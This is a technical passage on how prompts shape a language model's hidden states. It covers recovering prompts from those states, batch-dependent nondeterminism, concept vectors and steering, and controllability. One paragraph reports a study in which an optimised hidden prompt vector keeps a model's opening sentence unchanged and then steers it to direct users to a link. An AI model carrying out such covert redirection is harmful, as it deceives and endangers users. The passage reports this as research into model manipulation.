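Słowikowski and Majewski tried a different search on GPT-2, using ten-token prompts from web text. Their method adjusts the vector freely until the end and only then looks for a nearby token that reproduces the state, whereas SipIt repeatedly tests real tokens along the way. With up to 1,000 steps of adjustment and 2,000 candidate tokens, their method recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. A faster version with 600 steps and 100 candidates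 recovered 35%, and 10% on sentences from Wikipedia.

These failures come from the search and are not evidence against injectivity. Most of them involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others, and the right token was usually near the top of the list of candidates. Wrong tokens were also easy to detect. When the method recovered a prompt correctly, the states of the recovered text matched the intercepted ones almost perfectly. After a wrong token, the accumulated mismatch was about ten billion times as large by the end of the prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski also ran the published SipIt code on 100 prompts, and it recovered all of them. It took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 and 30.6 for the two slower versions of their own method.

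This matters for privacy because some systems run a model's first layers on the user's device and send only the hidden states to a server, on the assumption that nobody can read them. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules should treat stored hidden states as the user's text.

### Recording a token and acting on it

The results answer part of the doubt about prompting. When a user writes "be brief", someone with the right access can recover the word "brief" exactly from the hidden states. In terms of causal control, every change to a prompt almost surely changes the last hidden state, including changes nobody has tested.

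But the trace may have no effect on what the model writes. For example, we can give the toy model's vectors a third coordinate that the output weights ignore, so the score of "Hello" is still twice the first coordinate. The embedding of "formal" becomes (1, 0, 0), that of "greet" becomes (0, 1, 0), and "polite" gets (1, 0, 1) instead of sharing the embedding of "formal". "Formal greet" now ends in the state (0.5, 1.5, 0) and "polite greet" in (0.5, 1.5, 0.5). SipIt would tell the two prompts apart, but both give "Hello" a probability of 0.881.

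A trained model is about as unlikely to have output weights of exactly zero as it is to have two identical embeddings. Replacing a word therefore usually changes the probabilities slightly, though perhaps too little to matter. If the replacement raises the probability of "Hello" from 0.8810 to 0.8811, the answer changes in one draw out of ten thousand, and under greedy decoding it doesn't change at all.

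An experiment by Nikolaou and colleagues shows this in real models, though they designed it to look for collisions. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added the same ending to each: "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next word was always "dog". The last-token states were nevertheless all different, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two closest were 6.227 apart in the last layer, about ten times the smallest distance in the main test. So the last state carried a record of the whole Wikipedia passage while the passage made no difference to the next word. (It might have made a difference to later words, which the experiment didn't examine.)

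They found the same with prompts that asked for a translation or a sum after a few worked examples. Changing the separator in the examples from an arrow to a colon, for example, left the answer the same but moved the states clearly apart. The distance between two states, large or small, therefore doesn't measure how much the output will change. Llama's minimum distance of 0.001 in the first layer shows that a difference between two prompts can start out very small, but it could grow or fade in later layers, so its effect has to be checked in the output.

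This also affects how to interpret *probes*, the small classifiers that interpretability researchers often train to detect a property of the text, such as its language or sentiment, from the hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a probe's failure can't mean the information is missing. That seems right, but it also makes a probe's success less impressive. If the last state identifies the whole prompt, then every property of the prompt is a function of that state, even the number of times the letter "e" occurs. A powerful enough probe could find any of these properties, whether or not the model ever uses them. To show that the model uses one, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

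### What the output reveals about the states

SipIt works from the hidden states, which users normally can't see. They can read the output, but often not the system prompt. In control theory, a system is *observable* if its outputs are enough to work out its internal states. In *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models are observable in this sense.

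Anyone who has the weights and can see the whole context can get the hidden states by running the model on the same tokens. If part of the context is hidden, the visible text may not be enough to determine the states. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues put a single hidden token in front of an ordinary sentence that the user could see. They tried 100 different hidden tokens, used greedy decoding, and read up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of hidden tokens that led to exactly the same output made up about 35% of the total in GPT-2 and about 20% in LLaMA-2-7B. Within each group, every hidden token produced a different sequence of hidden states, even though the output was the same.

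These percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. The models are old, and a real system prompt may be thousands of tokens long, which should usually leave more visible signs than a single token. A user could also ask more revealing questions. Liu and colleagues searched for an input that would make GPT-2's hidden token as easy as possible to identify. With 1,000 possible hidden tokens, the input they found cut the largest group to about 1%, but it was a vector rather than text, so no user could type it.

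Their paper also says that many different texts produce each state, which conflicts with injectivity. It defines the meaning of a text as the set of all texts that lead to the same state. If Nikolaou and colleagues are right, that set almost surely contains only one text within the model's maximum length, so no two texts would have the same meaning. The experiments don't depend on this definition, only on the weaker fact that many states can lead to the same chosen word, which the prompts ending in "dog" confirm.

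*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the work, gives an example of how someone could exploit this. The user asks LLaMA-2-7B whether large language models are dangerous. With a harmless hidden prompt, the model explains what a language model is and what people use it for. Liu and colleagues then replaced the hidden prompt with a vector optimised to keep the beginning of the answer unchanged and alter the rest. The model gave the same first sentence, word for word, and then told the user to visit a link for more information. Until the link appeared, the user could not have known from the text which hidden prompt was in place. SipIt would find no match for the optimised vector, because no token has it as its embedding. The same problem arises with states that researchers have edited.

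## One prompt, eighty different answers

If the tokens fix the hidden states, a model with greedy decoding should answer the same prompt in the same words every time. An experiment in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) seems to contradict this. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times with greedy decoding, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up only 78 times.

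The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later. The prompt was the same each time, so the differences must have come from something else.

### Adding the same numbers in a different order

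Language models compute with *floating-point* numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Because the computer rounds after each step, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰ when added to it, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

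Ordinary numbers show the same effect in BF16, a 16-bit format that many models run in. BF16 keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the distance to the next number and is rounded away. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that distance, so the total rounds up to 1.0078.

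A forward pass consists largely of sums like this, many with thousands of terms. The server does them on a graphics processor (GPU), which has many cores working at once. To use the GPU efficiently, it processes several users' requests together in a *batch*. If the batch is large, each core can do whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the partial results. In the example, one core might get the 1 and another the two small numbers, which would change the total from 1 to 1.0078.

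The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and it can change in the middle of a reply as other requests arrive and finish. The same tokens can therefore lead to slightly different hidden states at different times.

### From a rounding error to a different word

These errors usually don't affect greedy decoding, because one token is much more probable than the others. In the toy model, "formal greet" gives "Hello" a score of 1 and "Hey" a score of −1, so an error of 0.01 doesn't change the answer. But "greet" alone gives both a score of 0, so even a tiny error decides the answer. Yuan and colleagues recorded a near-tie in a real model. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

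In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing requests in batches of different sizes with a reference run that always added numbers in the same order. In five models, on maths and coding problems, the batch changed the chosen token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. If each step independently had a 0.5% chance of changing, a 100-token answer would come out unchanged about 61% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer less than 1% of the time.

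After the first changed token, the two runs have different contexts and therefore different hidden states. Chu and colleagues measured this in the keys and values that the model stores for each position. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the deviation from the reference stayed small and flat until the first changed token, then jumped about 40-fold. Rounding caused the small deviation, and the different token in the context caused the jump.

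### Thread timing or batch size

Researchers disagree about why the order of addition varies. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to thread scheduling, meaning the order depends on which of the GPU's parallel threads happens to finish first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) also mentions thread scheduling. If this is right, the same calculation could give different results on the same machine even with no other users.

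Thinking Machines Lab quotes and rejects the explanation from Yuan and colleagues. Finishing order matters only if the cores add their results to a shared total as they finish, which is called an *atomic add*. A typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. As a check, the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

It then replaced the model's *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were now identical. This shows the variation came from the arithmetic but doesn't quite settle the dispute, because a fixed order of addition would also remove any effect of timing.

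A better test is to run the same text alone twice and then in a batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) did this in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* with a small Qwen model over 32,640 steps. The two solo runs chose the same token at every step, but running the text in a batch of 32 changed the token at 62 steps. At all 62, the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart.

They also found that the errors vanished at certain batch sizes. With sequences of 384 tokens, a batch of 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at 54.3% of steps, but a batch of 32 changed it at none. A fixed rule that chooses the order of addition based on the size of the calculation could easily produce this pattern, whereas random timing would be unlikely to.

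The cause is slightly broader than batch size. Fu and colleagues kept the number of requests fixed and filled the rest of each batch with randomly chosen questions, and the probabilities still varied between runs. The lengths of the other questions may explain this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, cuts long prompts into chunks to fill a fixed quota of tokens. Where it cuts one prompt can depend on the length of another, and the cut affects the order in which numbers are added.

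The batch explanation therefore seems right for ordinary forward passes on a single GPU, if "batch" includes the sizes of everything in it. Timing could still matter in software that uses atomic adds.

### Hardware, number formats and test scores

The results of Yuan and colleagues hold whichever explanation of the cause is right. They tested four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One of the tests was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with slightly finer rounding than BF16, and FP32 is a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits.

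| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so an early change can affect more text. Their answer lengths also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens per problem in BF16. But AIME'24 has few problems, each worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points.

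FP32 still rounds, but the errors are so small that they rarely change a token. On MATH500, more than 90% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed somewhere between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. However, FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps the share of differing answers below 3.4%.

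The number format also affects the answer. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models and prompts on the same hardware in BF16 and FP16. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs in the two formats.

### The cost of identical answers

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't use the fastest order of addition for each batch. In a speed test with a smaller Qwen model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with standard software, 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after improving the attention step.

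SGLang later built on these kernels. LMSYS tested it with 50 trials per test and got up to 18 different outputs from one prompt in normal mode. In deterministic mode, every test produced exactly one distinct output. The deterministic mode was 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and for work that others need to reproduce.

Chu and colleagues reduce the overhead by recomputing a step in a fixed order only when its top two scores are nearly tied. For Llama-3.1-8B, their system recomputed 18.56% of steps and made every answer in the tests reproducible. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has more near-ties and needed about half of its steps recomputed. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained a model to leave a larger gap between its top two scores. This cut the number of changed tokens by 35% but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

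An ordinary transformer layer has one MLP, but a layer in a *mixture-of-experts* model has several (the experts), and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. A rounding error could therefore tip a near-tie between two experts, just as it can between two words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that the routing can interact with the make-up of the batch and with the way a server balances the load between experts, though it isn't necessarily random. If the server limits how many tokens each expert can take, another user's tokens could fill an expert and force some of yours to go elsewhere. Your hidden states would then depend on what other people had written, and not only on how much.

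Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and batch-invariant kernels were enough to make its 1,000 answers identical. But all the requests contained the same prompt, so the experiment only weakly tested competition from other people's text. The first version of SGLang's deterministic mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models.

### What the prompt still controls

The claim that the tokens fix the hidden states assumes that the arithmetic stays the same, and a busy server breaks that condition. A more exact version for a shared server is

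hidden states = F(tokens, execution conditions)

where the execution conditions include the batch, the number format, the hardware and the software. The weights are fixed as before.

The prompt still has causal control over the hidden states, because changing it under fixed execution conditions changes them. The batch is a second cause. All 1,000 runs began with the same 102 tokens of an answer about the person named in the prompt, and then the batch changed "Queens, New York" to "New York City" in some runs.

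Predictive control is reduced more, but how much depends on what the user wants to predict. Someone who sends the Feynman prompt can be confident of getting a short biography, but they can't know which of at least 80 texts it will be, because that depends on server traffic they can't see. To predict a long answer word for word, they would need control of the server or a provider that offers batch-invariant kernels.

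This variation is different from deliberate sampling. The developer can turn sampling off, or repeat the same draws by reusing a *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, but the rounding can still vary either way. In the toy model, suppose "formal greet" gives "Hello" a probability of 0.881 in one batch and 0.880 in another. If the random number is 0.8805, the answer is "Hello" in the first batch and "Hey" in the second, even with the same seed. SGLang's deterministic mode keeps both the arithmetic and the draws the same from run to run, so even sampled answers repeat exactly.

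Fu and colleagues studied how rounding changes the probabilities, with 50 runs for each of four models, across several batch sizes and four kinds of GPU. The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. This follows from the softmax. After "greet" in the toy model, the scores are equal, and raising the score of "Hello" by 0.1 would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.525. After "greet formal", the gap between the scores is 6, and widening it by 0.1 would raise the higher-scoring word's probability only from 0.9975 to 0.9978. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how vulnerable an answer is, so a developer could find the vulnerable answers without repeating the prompt hundreds of times.

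An average over many sampled answers can also be easier to reproduce than one greedy answer. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 0.37 points across six configurations.

### When the meaning changes too

Counting texts as different exaggerates the problem if they mean the same thing. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, for example, because Queens is part of New York City. Thinking Machines Lab counted distinct texts and didn't check how many of the 80 disagreed about a fact.

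Tasks with a right answer better show how often the meaning changes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a study of programs that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, ran the same starting instruction several times on servers with varying load. On tasks that only required sorting questions into categories, at most 0.7% to 1.5% of the items changed between right and wrong from one run to another. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that need longer answers, up to 9.8% changed. Accuracy on GSM8K still stayed between 61.0% and 64.3%, since many of the changes cancelled out. The average can therefore look steady even though the answer to a particular problem could well change on the next run.

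The consequences can be greater for *agents*, systems that let a model use tools and act on the results. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-service agent can either look up an order or pass the case to a human. The two commands differ by only a few tokens but lead to different actions.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran three models with two sets of tools, ten times for each setting. Even with greedy decoding, one agent based on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems, depending on the run. Greedy decoding delayed the first difference between two runs. For Qwen3-32B with the simpler set of tools, the median position of the first difference was token 32 with greedy decoding and token 9 with sampling.

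Results on individual problems varied more than the totals. Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, solved 35.4% of the problems in an average greedy run with one set of tools, but solved about 60% at least once in five attempts. It ran on Mistral's own servers, so rounding may not be the only cause of the difference.

In one case, Bjarnason and colleagues could trace the difference between a failed run and a successful one to a few words. Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, steps through numbered pages. Two greedy runs produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved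 the problem. The runs split before either used a tool, so differences in the files or the tools' output can't have caused the split.

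## Instructions that change what a model represents internally

Changing the separator in the examples changes a model's hidden states, and so does a rounding error. A change in the states alone therefore doesn't show that the computation follows an instruction's meaning. If the computation does follow the meaning, an instruction about aquariums should move the states in a direction related to aquariums, and "think about aquariums" should move them further in that direction than "don't think about aquariums".

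Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether instructions change what a model represents internally in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The prompt asked the model to write a short sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and nothing else. It also told the model either to think or not to think about an unrelated word while writing. Lindsey measured the hidden states at the tokens of the written sentence. Those tokens are the same under both instructions, so a consistent difference between the states has to come from the instruction.

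### Measuring a concept

To check whether a hidden state represents aquariums, one first needs a direction that corresponds to aquariums. Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about aquariums." and recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average state for 100 other words, such as "gondolas" and "honey". This removes whatever the prompts have in common, such as being requests for information. The result is the *concept vector* for aquariums, and Lindsey made one for each of 50 words.

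The same method works in the toy model. "Formal greet" ends in the state (0.5, 1.5) and "casual greet" in (−0.5, 1.5), so the average is (0, 1.5). Subtracting this average from the first state gives the concept vector for "formal", (0.5, 0).

To measure how strongly a concept appears in a state h, Lindsey used the *cosine similarity* between h and the concept vector c:

cos(h, c) = (h · c) / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

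The cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the toy concept "formal", it is 0.32 after the prompt "formal greet", 0 after "greet" alone and −0.32 after "casual greet".

Lindsey also compared the same states with the concept vectors of 100 control words, including "ghosts" and "beef". If an instruction about aquariums raised the similarity to "ghosts" as much as the similarity to "aquariums", the increase would reflect something general, such as the presence of a second task.

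### "Think" and "don't think"

Lindsey ran the experiment on Claude models from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. When told to "think about" a concept, every model represented it more strongly than the control words, and more strongly than when told "don't think about" it. Most models represented the concept more strongly than the control words even when told not to think about it.

These are averages, and individual cases varied a lot. In Opus 4.1, the concept was strong at some tokens of the sentence and weak at others, with no obvious pattern. The effect also depended on which sentence and word Lindsey paired. Someone could therefore predict which instruction would produce the stronger average, but not how strong the concept would be at a given token.

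The difference between the two instructions typically appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. In the last layer, the concept's representation was still above the baseline in the Claude 3 models but had fallen back to it in Opus 4.1. The probabilities for the next token come from the last layer, so in Opus 4.1 the concept had almost no effect on the next token. It could still affect later tokens, because attention in the middle layers uses the states at earlier positions. The older, less capable models generally showed a larger difference between "think" and "don't think".

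Lindsey tried other wordings to check whether the word "aquariums" in the prompt simply affects the later states, with a nearby negative word weakening the effect. Promising a reward for thinking about the word, or threatening a punishment, worked about as well as the direct instructions. But in Opus 4.1, the difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent when the prompt said "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums". The same was true when the prompt offered the model a reward or a punishment if the *user* thought about aquariums, though this prompt has nearly the same words as the effective one, with "I" in place of "you". So the states depended on whom the condition applied to, as well as on whether the words were positive or negative.

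Lindsey suggests that leakage is still part of the explanation. Attention probably carries a little of every earlier word forward, which would explain why the concept shows up even when the instruction is "don't think". The instruction might also mark the coming sentence as one where the concept deserves attention. This is speculation that he doesn't test.

### What happens without an instruction

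Lindsey's baseline used other words in the same prompts. To find out whether "don't think about aquariums" strengthens or weakens a model's representation of aquariums, one also needs a prompt without any such instruction. Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, included this comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and used a different method to find directions.

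Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, starts from what a hidden state does to the output. A *Jacobian* is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in one vector on another. For each layer l, Gurnee and colleagues computed

J(l) = average of ∂h(last, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

over 1,000 texts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. This is the average effect of a small change at layer l on the last layer's states, now or later in the text. Multiplying the output weights by J(l) gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a state along the direction for "orange" raises, on average, the score of "orange" at that position or a later one.

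In the toy model, changing the first of the two embeddings changes the first state by 2 times as much and the second state by 0.5 times as much. Changing the second embedding changes the second state by 1.5 times as much. These three factors average 1.33, and the output weights for "Hello" are (2, 0), so the lens direction for "Hello" at layer 0 is (2.67, 0).

The lens ranks all tokens by how strongly their directions appear in a state. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Halfway through "crookedly", the top-ranked token was "orange" across a range of layers. In the last few layers it was "edly", the rest of the word.

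When the model was told to evaluate 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared in the later layers and "seven" in layers after that. Neither number was in the prompt or the sentence, so attention couldn't have copied them forward and the model had to compute them. This is stronger evidence against the leakage explanation than the aquarium example.

Over many trials without an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared at the top of the lens. With "think about", it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and the share tended to rise with model size. With "ignore", it appeared much less often, but still more often than with no instruction. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect in people, who think of a white bear more when someone asks them not to.

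So relative to "think about", the word "ignore" has the effect one would expect, but relative to saying nothing it has the opposite effect. A user who wants a concept to stay out of the hidden states should leave it out of the prompt. (This doesn't settle whether it will also appear in the output.)

The exact wording matters too. Gurnee and colleagues found that "don't think about" suppresses a concept less than "ignore" does, and that a bare mention can bring it up almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. This is compatible with Lindsey's result for "I often think about aquariums", because Lindsey looked at the difference between a positive and a negative wording, and two wordings can both bring up a concept strongly without differing much.

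In a separate test with 40 concepts, the concept named in the instruction reached the lens's top five at some token of the copied sentence in nearly every trial, whether the instruction was positive or negative. The model copied the sentence correctly every time. By this measure, "don't think about" failed almost completely, but the measure requires only one strong token, whereas Lindsey's averages also count the tokens where the concept is weak.

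"Don't think about" also moved the hidden states in directions that "think about" didn't, so it is more than a weaker version of the same instruction. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, but neither ever appeared under "think about". In the base model, the version before the training that turns it into an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively read these words as the model's assessment of its own failure to suppress the concept. They add that they haven't shown that the failure causes the words. The instruction alone might be enough, since people who write about trying not to think of something often write about failing.

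An ordinary question can have a similar effect without naming the concept it brings up. Gurnee and colleagues put one of two questions before the same passage, asking either for the next word or for the next word's part of speech. When the question asked for the part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. They appeared nowhere when it asked for the next word, although the model correctly continued with an adjective, "unacceptable". The model must have used some grammatical information in both cases, so a concept's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

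### New meanings from examples

A prompt can also rearrange a model's representations through examples alone, without any instruction. This finding comes from *In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned everyday words such as "apple" and "bird" to the points of a square grid, so that neighbours on the grid were unrelated in meaning. The prompt was a random walk on the grid, written as a long list of words in which each word was a neighbour of the one before, and it never mentioned a grid.

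Park and colleagues then averaged each word's hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B and reduced these averages to two dimensions, keeping the directions in which they varied most. With a short context, the layout reflected the words' ordinary meanings. With hundreds of words of context, the layout changed quite suddenly to recognisably resemble the grid, and the model also got better at continuing the walk with a valid neighbour. When the words already had a strong order, as the days of the week do, the new layout appeared but didn't replace the old one.

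A fairly simple process could produce the grid. If each word's state takes in a little of the previous word, as it does through averaging in the toy model, neighbours' states would move closer together, because the previous word in a random walk is always a neighbour. The grid would then appear even if no later layer used it.

Later work gives this possibility some support. Lepori and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models could apply such newly learned structures to simple tasks. Open models struggled to do so even when their hidden states encoded the structure. Finding a structure in the hidden states therefore isn't evidence that the model can use it, though the result doesn't show that the layout never matters.

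### Does the direction affect the output?

The same problem arises with aquariums, because a concept vector is a measure that researchers construct, and a state can move along it without any effect on the output. In the three-number version of the toy model, "formal greet" ends in the state (0.5, 1.5, 0) and "polite greet" in (0.5, 1.5, 0.5). Subtracting their average from the state for "polite greet" gives the concept vector for "polite", (0, 0, 0.25). The cosine similarity between this vector and the last state is 0.30 for "polite greet" and 0 for "formal greet", so the measure perfectly distinguishes the two prompts. But adding any amount of the vector to the last state would not change the probability of "Hello", because the output weights ignore the third number.

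In another experiment, Lindsey used activation steering with the same 50 concept vectors to edit the states, because measuring alone can't show whether a direction matters. In one prompt, Lindsey asked the model what word it thought of when it read the sentence that followed, and in another, to repeat the sentence. In both cases, Lindsey added the vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", to the states at the sentence's tokens. At moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could name a word related to bread in reply to the first prompt and still repeat the sentence exactly in reply to the second. All the models did well above chance, but Lindsey noticed that the Opus models did substantially worse without the words "Answer immediately" in the prompt.

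This helps explain why the sentence in the aquarium experiment did not change. Whether the direction affects the output depends on what the prompt asks for.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that most of a concept vector may have little to do with what the model reports. They built concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a combination of up to 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They then asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another by editing the hidden states. Editing along the lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An edit of the same size along the remainder did so in 5%. A rise in cosine similarity to a whole concept vector could therefore come mostly from a part that barely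 affects the answer.

Their method for exchanging two concepts is more precise than adding a vector. Let V contain the directions for the old and the new concept, let c be the amounts of each in the state h, and let σ(c) be the same two amounts in reverse order. The edited state is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The part of the state perpendicular to the two directions does not change. For example, if the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the toy state (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) becomes (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the probability of "Hello" rises from 0.881 to 0.998.

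One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, similar exchanges made the matching new answer the top answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

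The "ant" direction might contain a little of "6", in which case the exchange would just insert the answer. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the unspoken concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than exchanging the answers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

A concept can be present in a model without being used. The clearest example is a test on passages whose language was not named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens regardless of the question. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped it for "French" across the tokens of the question.

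| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. The "Spanish" direction had a strong effect on the first four answers and almost no effect on the last two, even though continuing a Spanish passage in Spanish requires information about the language. That information must have reached the output through something other than this direction. Measuring the direction alone would not have distinguished these cases.

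In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues traced the effect of a prompt's wording through to the answer. They showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, and then to reply with one letter. After "happy", words like "repeat" were prominent in the lens and the model answered A. After "sad", words like "switch" were prominent and it answered B. When they swapped the "repeat" and "switch" directions without changing the prompts, the "happy" prompt gave B and the "sad" prompt gave A. The wording had changed the direction, which in turn changed the answer. This is better evidence of meaningful causal control than the aquariums provide, because it links the measured shift to what the model wrote.

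Exchanges often fail. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, Gurnee and colleagues used the same exchange for several questions about each item, such as the capital, language and continent of France. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens, especially number words. The model may handle small numbers in another way, or its direction for a number may not match that of any single token. The model may therefore still use a concept even when the exchange fails. A successful exchange shows that the direction can change the answer, but the edited state may be one that no prompt would have produced.

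## Searching for a prompt that produces a chosen word

Gurnee and colleagues could change a model's answer by editing its hidden states, but most users can only change the prompt. They can get the answer they want only if it is reachable, meaning that some prompt produces it. Engineers ask the same kind of question in control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and cruise control. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied control theory to trained language models, apparently in the first experiments of this kind.

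### Prompting as a control problem

In this set-up, part of the prompt is fixed text called the *state*, such as the start of an encyclopedia article. The rest is the *control input*, a string of up to k tokens placed before the state. The model chooses the next token by greedy decoding. The *reachable set* contains every token that at least one control input of up to k tokens makes the model choose.

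When the state in the toy model is "greet", the control input "formal" leads to "Hello" and "casual" leads to "Hey", so both answers are reachable with k = 1. If we add a third possible answer, "Bye", with output weights (0, −2), its score is −2 times the second coordinate of the last hidden state. That coordinate is always positive after a prompt ending in "greet", because no word's embedding has a negative second coordinate. The score of "Bye" is therefore always negative, while the higher of the other two scores is never below zero, so "Bye" is unreachable from "greet" however long the control input is.

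Nobody has a proof like this for a word in a large model, so researchers have to search. They also can't check every state and every target, which full controllability would require. Bhargava and colleagues therefore use a statistical measure. A model is *k-ε controllable* on a collection of states and targets if

P(no control input of at most k tokens reaches the target) ≤ ε

For example, if control inputs of at most 10 tokens reach the target in 97 of 100 cases, ε is 0.03.

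### Three models and ten tokens

The states were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage and target, a program searched for a control input that made the model produce the target. It repeatedly proposed changes, kept those that made the target more probable, and allowed more tokens if a short input failed. The table shows how often it succeeded with a control input of at most 10 tokens.

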